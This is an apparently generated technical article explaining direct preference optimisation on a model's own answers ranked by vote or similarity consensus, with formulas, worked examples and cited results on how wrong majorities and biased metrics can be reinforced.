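# Direct preference optimisation on a model's own answers ranked by consensus, and the risk of amplifying its biases

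## What does it mean to train a model on its own preferences?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same question, with one response in each pair labelled "better" and the other "worse". In the original method, people supply the labels. Since 2024, researchers have also used a version that needs no human labels. The model answers each question several times, a program counts how often each final answer comes up, and training then favours a response with a common answer over a response with a rare one. This version needs no answer key, so it is attractive where correct answers are unknown or expensive to obtain. The concern is that a model trained towards its own most common answers will repeat its mistakes more often.

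A "preference" here is a ranking of one response above another in a data set, and it implies nothing about what a model wants.

### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding procedure picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. With x for the question, y for the response and y_t for its t-th token,

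$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens that came before. If three tokens in a row have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the three-token response has probability 0.18. Long responses have minute probabilities, so the formulas below use logarithms.

Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding procedure, always takes the most probable token, so under fixed conditions it returns the same response every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Because the model computes each token from the text before it, a different token early on can lead two runs on the same question to follow different lines of reasoning and reach different answers.

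Temperature, written T, controls how much the draws vary. It divides every score before the softmax, so that token i, with score z_i, has probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
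|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for detail | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring option, and a high one spreads it out. This affects any method that counts agreement. At a temperature close to zero, all the samples are the same because they had no real chance to differ, so their agreement carries no information.

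### Taking the most common answer

Anyone who samples several answers has to choose among them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a rule that they called self-consistency: sample many step-by-step solutions, set the reasoning aside, and return the most common final answer. If a_1, …, a_m are the final answers of m samples, the rule returns

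$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, so the sum counts the samples that end in the answer a. "arg max" picks the answer with the largest count, and dividing that count by m gives the answer's vote share.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions used different reasoning but both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers.

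On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues also tried ranking the samples by the probability that the model assigned to each, but this helped far less than voting. On PaLM-540B, the length-adjusted probabilities of different solutions to a question were so close that they barely distinguished right from wrong. Vote share was more informative, since the model was more often correct on questions where more of its samples agreed.

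Voting works only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard for essays. Voting also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. In another of the 2022 examples, sampled solutions correctly said that Albany, Georgia is not the most populous American Albany, but cited inaccurate population figures in their reasoning.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

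Unlike self-consistency, which leaves the model unchanged, training changes the model's probabilities, usually in stages. Pretraining raises the probability of each next token in an enormous body of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this stage weights every token equally, whatever its quality, so the resulting model cannot distinguish preferred outputs from others. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the process on selected example responses. After that, developers have often used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and updates make high-reward responses more probable. When the reward comes from human judgement, developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people prefer.

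Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. Their training data consist of preference pairs. A preference pair is a question x with a chosen response y_w (w for "winning") and a rejected response y_l (l for "losing"). Write ρ(y) for the probability of a response under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy:

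$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

- π_θ is the policy, the customary name for the model in training. The subscript θ stands for its adjustable parameters.
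- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy against which DPO measures change. It is normally the model as it stood before this training began.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the policy to the reference model.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). It squeezes any number into the range between zero and one, and σ(0) is one half.
- 𝔼 denotes the average over the data set 𝒟 of preference pairs.

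The ratio ρ(y) is above one when a response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and below one when it has become less probable. The loss falls when ρ for the chosen response rises relative to ρ for the rejected one. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are one and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The sigmoid then gives two thirds, and the loss drops to about 0.41. But the loss would be the same if the chosen response had become half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable. Because the loss depends on the two ratios only through their relative size, it is safer to say that DPO makes the chosen response *relatively* more likely.

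The formula comes from a reinforcement-learning problem: find the policy with the highest average reward r(x, y), minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger β shrinks the exponent and keeps the solution closer to the reference model. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one response beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. The term in Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is the expression inside the loss, and minimising the loss amounts to finding the policy under which the recorded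 preferences are most probable.

Each update pushes the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs where the policy still favours the rejected response relative to the reference model. The formula has no term for correctness, so whether training favours correct answers depends on where the labels come from.

### From majority answers to preference pairs

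Taking labels from the model grew out of methods for improving its answers without training. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) describes the common approach as fine-tuning the model to build in the gains from techniques such as self-consistency. The history below involves models that are long out of date.

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 solutions per question from PaLM-540B, kept all those that ended in the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on them without gold labels (correct answers from an outside source). Single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost what the original model had reached by majority vote. With voting, the fine-tuned model reached 82.1%. This was supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, so there were no rejected responses. The researchers acknowledge that the majority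 answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but on the GSM8K training questions wrong majorities tended to have smaller vote shares. They also report that the best sampling temperature rose from 0.7 before training to 1.2 afterwards, and suggest that this was because training had concentrated the model's output distribution.

A second method is to have the model grade its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 70B write four responses to each prompt and then grade each out of five against written criteria. The highest- and lowest-graded responses formed a preference pair for DPO. After two rounds of sampling, building pairs and training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of instruction following had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Over the same two rounds, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The grading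 may not have caused this drop, because the prompts contained little mathematics, which the paper suggests is why gains in reasoning were weak.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found more direct evidence against self-judging in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to review and revise their own answers without outside feedback. On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review. They also had copies of GPT-3.5 debate one another, and compared this with a plain vote over the same number of responses. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%. These results are weak evidence of how well current models can check their work, because they come from the models of 2023. They do explain why researchers who wanted to train on reasoning problems switched from asking a model to judge its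 answers to counting how often it gave each one. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept the cycle of generating pairs and training on them with DPO, but ranked the responses by votes.

Both kinds of score come from the parameters that training is about to change, but they have different requirements and fail in different ways. A self-judging model writes an evaluation of its answer, and the grade it gives becomes the score. This works for essays as well as arithmetic, but the grade reflects any biases the model has as a judge. A consensus score measures how strongly one sampled answer agrees with the model's other answers to the same question, without a written evaluation. It therefore requires several samples and answers that a program can compare, and it goes wrong when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

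### What the score measures

Human labels add information from outside the model. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be able to recognise but should not assert half the time. A human labeller can reject the misconception. Consensus ranking favours whichever answer the model gives most often, so if six samples in ten repeat the misconception, DPO on consensus pairs will train the model towards it.

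Drawing more samples does not help when the model's most probable answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the vote's target as the answer the model gives with the highest probability, which would win a vote over unlimited samples. A finite vote is an estimate of that answer. If a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, three votes pick the correct answer about 65% of the time and 41 votes about 90% of the time. The failures are sampling errors, and a larger sample reduces them. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, three votes succeed about 35% of the time and 41 votes only about 10%. This is a wrong majority, and a larger sample makes the incorrect label more likely.

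Majority voting is still wrong often enough to matter. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions, sampling 16 responses each time. The majority answer was correct in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time, so in more than half of the failures no rule for choosing among the responses could have found it.

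Whether the method works therefore depends on how often the model's common answers are correct. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it already scores highly. It acknowledges that nobody can know in advance whether such a score tracks performance on a task, but treats past successes in self-training as strong evidence that it often does. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, in reinforcement learning, all rewards computed from the model's own outputs sharpen its initial distribution. This helps when the answers the model is confident in tend to be correct, but otherwise reinforces its errors.

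*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) isolates the effect of wrong labels in an experiment that also uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO. One model trained on gold labels, another on pseudo-labels (majority answers treated as correct), and a third on pseudo-labels with the incorrect ones masked. The second model improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, after the accuracy of its pseudo-labels had already begun to fall. The third remained stable, but the experimenters needed the correct answers to decide which pseudo-labels to mask.

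## How can agreement among answers be turned into a score?

Counting votes requires answers that match exactly, and two summaries of a news article almost never do. For open-ended text, researchers instead measure how similar the answers are. This extends the method to many more tasks, but another model usually measures the similarity, so its errors affect the score.

### Counting identical answers

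To rank k sampled responses y_1, …, y_k by votes, Prasad and colleagues give each one the score

$$V(y) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big(\text{ans}(y_m) = \text{ans}(y)\big),$$

where ans(y) is the final answer that a program extracts from the response y. Suppose that five of eight responses end in 18, two end in 20 and one ends in 9. Each response ending in 18 then has a vote share of 0.625, each ending in 20 has 0.25, and the last has 0.125. Every response counts its own vote, so no share can fall below 1/k.

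The count ignores the reasoning and treats every mismatch alike, so 20 is as much a mismatch with 18 as 9 is. "1/2" does not match "0.5" unless the extraction program converts one into the other.

Exact matches become rarer as answers get longer. In ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the solver works out details such as who lives in each of several houses and what they drink. The answer is a table, and two tables match only if every cell is the same. Prasad and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B seldom produced the same table twice, so they sampled 16 responses per puzzle instead of the 8 they used for mathematics.

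They also compared votes with ArmoRM, an off-the-shelf reward model, using gold labels as the standard. On all three of their data sets, votes ranked an incorrect response above a correct one less often than ArmoRM did, but produced more ties. The advantage was clearest on ZebraLogic, which is unlike ArmoRM's training data. Votes put 12.3% more pairs in the right order there.

### Why agreement often tracks correctness

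Self-consistency relies on faulty solutions tending to reach different answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over twelve wrong answers, at 0.05 each. Two samples are both correct with probability 0.4² = 0.16. They give the same wrong answer with probability 12 × 0.05² = 0.03. So when two samples agree, they are correct 84% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

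If all the mistakes fall on one wrong answer instead, two samples agree on that answer with probability 0.36, and a match is correct only 31% of the time. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the scatter of the errors is what makes agreement informative.

Prasad and colleagues measured the association with Somers' D, a statistic for how well one ranking predicts another. In this setting, take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect response. Let N₊ be the number of pairs in which the correct response has more votes, N₋ the number in which it has fewer, and N₀ the number of ties. Then

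$$D = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N_+ + N_- + N_0}.$$

A value of 1 means that the correct response always has more votes, and 0 means that votes do not help to tell the two apart. If there are no ties, a value of 0.80 means that the correct response has more votes in 90% of pairs and fewer in 10%. (Somers' D has a second version, which leaves tied votes out of the denominator. Prasad and colleagues do not state which they used, but they blame their low values at small k on a shortage of answers with more than one vote, which fits the version given here.)

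| Samples per question | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | – | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.65 | – | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.89 | – | 0.93 |

With two samples, a response can have only one vote or two, so many pairs tie. More samples break these ties, though on ZebraLogic going beyond eight brought almost no further gain.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that the association is weakest on MATH, a set of competition problems, because the problems are hard and the model often fails to answer them consistently. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the association is strongest on ZebraLogic, where Llama-3 8B solved only 11.6% of the puzzles before training, compared with 14.5% of the MATH problems. A more likely reason is the number of possible wrong answers. A puzzle with three houses and two attributes has 36 possible tables, and one with five houses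 and five attributes has about 25 billion, so two samples are very unlikely to reach the same wrong table by chance.

These values probably overstate how well votes would rank a full set of samples, because Prasad and colleagues computed them only on the most-voted and least-voted response to each question. The figures are still relevant to training, since those are the responses that go into preference pairs. But even when the overall association is high, the model may keep repeating one mistake on some questions.

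Not every kind of internal agreement tracks correctness, because a model can explain a wrong answer faithfully. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, also use the term "self-consistency" and train with DPO, but their score measures whether a model's explanation depends on the same words of the question as its answer did. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama-3.1 8B averaged 18.6 out of 100 on this score when its answer was correct and 18.2 when it was wrong. The differences on other data sets were also small, and some went the other way.

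### Averaging similarity instead of counting matches

Translations and summaries contain no short final answer to extract. For these tasks, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, replaced the count of matches with an average of similarities. A small embedding model turns each response a into a vector e(a), a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

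$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{e(a)\cdot e(b)}{\lVert e(a)\rVert\,\lVert e(b)\rVert},$$

and the score of a response is its mean similarity to the other N − 1:

$$S(a_j) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \text{sim}(a_j, a_k).$$

Jiang and colleagues divide by N, which shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. The following invented example has four candidate translations:

| | A | B | C | D | Mean score |
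|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | 0.30 |

A comes first and D last. The calculation does not use the source sentence, so if A, B and C all translate an idiom in it literally and only D gives the real meaning, D still scores 0.30. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would then train the model towards A and away from the only correct translation.

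The scores also depend on which other responses are in the set. Without D, the means are 0.85 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.75 for C. C drops from second place to last because it had ranked above B only by being slightly more similar to D.

Jiang and colleagues do remove outliers before scoring. They sample 64 responses, group them by similarity and keep only the largest group, so that stray or off-topic responses don't distort the average. In their DPO experiments, skipping this step made the results worse for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but made little difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose responses were less noisy. A filter like this might well discard D in the example, in which case D could be neither the rejected response nor the chosen one.

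For translation, the resulting ranking is only loosely related to quality. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the ranking from MetricX, a model trained to predict human judgements of translations. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across two models and four languages, tau was between about 0.10 and 0.24, compared with less than 0.02 for a random ranking. Without ties, a tau of 0.24 means the two rankings order 62% of pairs the same way.

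The signal is still real. When Jiang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses and trained on the reversed pairs with DPO, the models nearly always ended up worse than before training. The best and worst of 64 responses, which are the only ones DPO uses, may also be easier to tell apart than two picked at random.

### Minimum Bayes risk

Researchers in machine translation were already using a more general form of the same idea, minimum Bayes risk decoding. The best output would be the one closest to the correct translation, but the correct translation is unknown, so the model's other samples stand in for it. If H is the set of samples and u(y, y′) is a measure of how good y would be if y′ were the correct output, the score is

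$$S(y) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y' \in H} u(y, y').$$

Researchers call u the utility. If u is one when two final answers match and zero otherwise, S(y) is the vote share. If u is cosine similarity, S(y) ranks answers as semantic voting does. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the winner as the medoid, the sample nearest the centre of the set.

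Computer programs can be compared exactly by their outputs, because two correct programs should produce the same output from the same input even if their text is entirely different. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) describes a method that runs every sampled program on a test input and selects the one whose results match those of the most other programs. The method does not require the correct outputs to be supplied, and it did better than every method in the comparison that did not run the code. However, programs that agree on the inputs tried may disagree on others. For example, a program that doubles a number and one that squares it both return 4 when the input is 2.

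For ordinary text, u is often a learned quality metric. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used BLEURT, which predicts human ratings by comparing a translation with a reference translation. Each sampled translation serves in turn as the reference for the others, and the resulting ranking supplies the pairs for DPO.

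A language model can also act as the judge. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave a judge model called Prometheus the question, one response to grade and another as the reference answer, and it returned a grade from one to five. Comparing each of 30 responses with all the others takes 870 judgements, whereas semantic voting needs only 30 embeddings and some quick arithmetic.

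The extra comparisons improved the selection. Wu and colleagues also had each judge grade each response without a reference, and chose the highest-graded one. With Llama-3 70B as judge, this raised the average score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, by 0.06 over greedy decoding, while grading against the other samples raised it by 0.41. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges are better at comparing a response with a reference than at grading it alone, and that averaging many grades reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

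Metrics and judges like these add information from outside the model, often from human ratings. If a model improves after training on such scores, agreement among its own answers may be only part of the reason.

### How consensus differs from confidence

A program can also score a single response from the probabilities the model assigned while writing it. One such score is the length-adjusted probability that worked less well than voting on PaLM-540B. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability at each step. With p_t(v) for the probability of token v at position t,

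$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, but if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. Low average entropy over the response means the model was usually confident about the next token.

A model's confidence in a particular wording can differ from its confidence in the answer. Suppose a model can express the correct answer in 90 ways, each with probability 0.01, and a wrong answer in only one way, with probability 0.1. The most probable single response is wrong, but 90% of samples will be correct, so a vote will almost always pick the right answer.

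Consensus depends on the model's confidence, because an answer's vote share estimates the model's total confidence in that answer across all the ways of reaching it.

Jiang and colleagues trained models with DPO on pairs chosen by each kind of score. Entropy sometimes gave the larger improvement, but it was much less reliable. They measured translation quality partly with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. For Llama-3 8B translating from German, BLEU fell from 20.2 to zero after training on entropy pairs, but rose to 20.8 after training on semantic-voting pairs.

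### Preferences of the similarity measure

A soft consensus score depends on the model's samples and on how their similarity is measured. Wu and colleagues held the samples fixed and changed the similarity measure. They averaged the win rates of five Llama models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has a judge compare responses with GPT-4's and corrects for length. Selecting responses with Prometheus raised the average by 3.6 percentage points over greedy decoding, and simple word overlap raised it by 1.3. The embedding model SFR-Embedder lowered it by 1.4.

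SFR-Embedder generally selected longer responses. Wu and colleagues also suggest that embedding models, which learn to tell passages apart at a broad level, miss finer differences between responses with similar meanings. Not all embedding models have this problem, as Nomic improved the win rate by 1.6 points on the two Llama models where Wu and colleagues tried it.

The choice of embedding model can also affect training. Jiang and colleagues repeated their DPO experiment on translation with four embedding models. The Qwen 1.5B model improved by a similar amount with each. The weaker Llama 1B model's average BLEU rose from 3.6 to 5.1 with the best embedding model, but fell to 3.5 with the worst.

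Learned quality metrics also miss some errors. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET, a widely used metric, is not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. Such a metric could score a translation with the wrong year as agreeing almost perfectly with one that has the right year.

The most direct evidence comes from human raters. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations of each text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with a range of metrics. On each metric that compares translations with references, the translations selected with that metric scored best. They also scored highly on related metrics, so checking the result with a second metric did not remove the problem. Human raters,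 who marked errors in six language pairs, generally found no improvement over greedy decoding when a single metric was used for selection, and in some cases found the selected translations significantly worse.

One Chinese sentence in the study means that the seller has not shipped an item yet but can do so in the afternoon. Selecting by MetricX gave a fluent translation in which the item is out of stock. Kovacs and colleagues point out that MetricX compares a translation only with the other samples, not with the source text, so a fluent invention that appears in many samples gets a high score. Combining metrics helped, presumably because they had different biases. Human raters preferred the candidates with the best average rank across several metrics to the translations from greedy decoding. Only one person rated each translation, so more raters would make the finding firmer.

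Those experiments selected outputs without changing the model. Yang and colleagues' DPO experiments show what can happen when a model trains on one metric's preferences. They varied β, the setting that holds the model to its reference model, for Chinese-to-English translation:

| | BLEURT (used to rank the pairs) | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| β = 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
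| β = 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| β = 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| β = 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

A small β let the model move far from its starting point. Its BLEURT score rose the most, but the two metrics not used in the ranking fell well below their starting values. Yang and colleagues noticed that these models tended to produce repetitive text. Anyone who judged the training by BLEURT alone would have picked β = 0.3, despite the worse scores on both other metrics.

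## How do the best and worst answers become a training pair?

A consensus score ranks all the responses to a question, but a preference pair needs only two of them. Self-Consistency Preference Optimisation (ScPO), by Prasad and colleagues, uses a response with the most votes as the chosen response and one with the fewest as the rejected response. Experiments with other kinds of score suggest that the worst response is not always the best one to reject. DPO can make both responses in a pair less probable, and ScPO's loss contains a second term that counteracts this.

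### The ScPO procedure

ScPO starts with a model and a set of questions without answers. Each round has seven steps:

1. Generate extra questions. For mathematics, Prasad and colleagues showed Llama-3 8B Instruct four questions from the training set and asked for another of similar difficulty. For logic puzzles, they had it rewrite an existing puzzle with new names and details.
2. Sample 8 responses to each question, or 16 for puzzles, at a temperature of 0.7.
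3. Extract the final answers and count the votes.
4. Drop every question on which no answer reaches a threshold, such as half of the votes. This also removes generated questions that have no sensible answer.
5. Pick the chosen response at random from those with the most-voted answer, and the rejected response at random from those with the least-voted answer.
6. Train the model on the pairs with a weighted form of DPO. The reference model is the model as it stood at the start of the round.
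7. Begin the next round with the newly trained model, which now generates the responses and serves as the reference model.

After one round of training, the model's answers agree more often, which makes pairs harder to build. If all eight responses end in the same answer, there is nothing to reject, so Prasad and colleagues drew eight more at a temperature of 1.2 to try to get a different answer. In the second round, they also raised the vote threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH. For puzzles, where identical tables are rare, two matching responses out of 16 were enough in the first round.

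The training pairs need no gold labels, but the experiments used some. Prasad and colleagues held back about 800 labelled GSM8K questions, and a similar number from MATH, to tune the settings and decide which version of each model to keep. ZebraLogic has no spare questions, so they reused the training length that worked best on MATH. ScPO can also use gold labels where they exist, pairing a correct response with an incorrect one and giving the pair full weight.

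### A worked example

Suppose five of the eight responses to a question end in 42, two in 40 and one in 17. Five votes pass a threshold of one half, so the program picks one of the responses ending in 42 as the chosen response and the one ending in 17 as the rejected response. It does not use the other six. Training therefore never directly lowers the probability of responses ending in 40, even though 40 is the model's most common alternative to 42.

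The weight of the pair is its vote margin divided by the number of samples:

$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k} = \frac{5-1}{8} = 0.5.$$

A question whose answers split 7–1 gets a weight of 0.75, and one whose answers split 4–2–2 gets 0.25. A 4–4 tie gets zero, so it has no effect on training.

The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right) \;-\; \frac{\alpha w}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

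The first part is the DPO loss multiplied by the weight. The second part, the likelihood term, gets smaller as the chosen response becomes more probable. |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen response, and α sets the strength of the likelihood term. Prasad and colleagues used β = 0.5 and α = 1.

At the start of training both ratios are one, so the DPO part is 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35. If the model gives each of the chosen response's 100 tokens a probability of 0.8, the likelihood term adds 0.5 × 0.22, or about 0.11. The loss doesn't depend on the correct answer, so these numbers would be the same if that answer were 40.

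### The first training step

The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes as each of the model's parameters changes. Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g_l that of the rejected response's. Leaving the likelihood term aside for now, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived for DPO means that training moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = w\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}.$$

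At the start m is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the coefficient is wβ/2. For the 5–2–1 question it is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125. The coefficient shrinks as the model favours the chosen response more strongly, falling to about 0.03 when m reaches 2.

Following g_w raises the log-probability of the chosen response, and going against g_l lowers that of the rejected one. But both responses depend on the same parameters, so each push also affects the other response. For a small step of size η, the changes are approximately

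$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx \eta\,\frac{w\beta}{2}\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\right),$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx \eta\,\frac{w\beta}{2}\left(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right).$$

The dot product g_w · g_l measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. If it is zero, the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, as intended. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, reach the same factor of β/2 for ordinary DPO. They then assume that the dot product is close to zero, which they say is roughly true of large models.

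But if the dot product is larger than ‖g_w‖², the first expression is negative and the chosen response becomes less probable too. The gap between the two responses still widens, because subtracting the second expression from the first leaves a multiple of ‖g_w − g_l‖², which can't be negative. So the loss can fall steadily while the chosen response becomes less probable.

### What the threshold and the weights contribute

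A higher threshold gives better pairs but fewer of them. Prasad and colleagues measured this trade-off on MATH, using the gold labels to check the pairs but not for training. The accuracy gap in the table is the accuracy of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones.

| Threshold | Votes needed out of 8 | Accuracy gap (points) | Training pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 14.46% |
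| 0.1 | 1 | 18 | 6,700 | 15.44% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 44 | 2,400 | 16.34% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 57 | 1,800 | 17.36% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 68 | 700 | 14.76% |

A threshold of 0.1 excludes nothing, since every answer has at least one vote in eight. Raising it to 0.5 improved test accuracy, although it removed almost three quarters of the pairs. At 0.7 the pairs were better still, but nearly all the improvement in accuracy disappeared. Prasad and colleagues suspect that 700 pairs were too few, and too alike, to train a model of this size. That is plausible, but raising the threshold changes both the quality and the quantity of the data. Training on 700 pairs drawn at random from the 0.5 set would have separated the two effects.

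Even with the best threshold, many of the chosen responses were wrong, and these trained the model towards mistakes. Two different answers can't both be correct, so a 57-point gap in accuracy between the chosen and rejected responses means that between 57% and about 79% of the chosen ones were right.

To test the weights, Prasad and colleagues trained on the same pairs with every weight set to one. After one round, the model trained with the weighted loss scored 61.03% on GSM8K and 17.36% on MATH, compared with 58.53% and 15.92% for the unweighted loss. These gains are modest (2.5 points on GSM8K is about 33 of 1,300 questions), and they shrank to about one point on both data sets after the second round. When the second-round MATH models took a majority vote over eight samples instead of giving a single answer, the unweighted model did better, by 25.58% to 24.58%.

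### Choosing the rejected response

In ScPO the rejected answer often has only one vote out of eight, and sometimes it comes from the extra samples at the higher temperature. Such a response is probably wrong, but it may contain a kind of mistake the model seldom makes. A garbled calculation, for example, is easy to tell from a sound one. Jin and colleagues object to using the least probable response as the rejected one because the pair is often trivially easy to separate and the model learns little from it.

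In the 5–2–1 example, rejecting 40 instead of 17 would target the mistake the model makes more often. But if 42 is wrong, 40 is more likely than 17 to be correct, so rejecting 40 carries a greater risk of training the model against the correct answer.

The most thorough comparison of rejected responses uses a reward model instead of votes. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 400 responses to each prompt, scored them with ArmoRM and trained models with DPO on different pairings. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one worked well for small samples but not for large ones. Llama-3 8B Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

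They then kept the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and varied which response was rejected. In the table, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the 400 responses to a prompt.

| Score of the rejected response | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| Lowest of all | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
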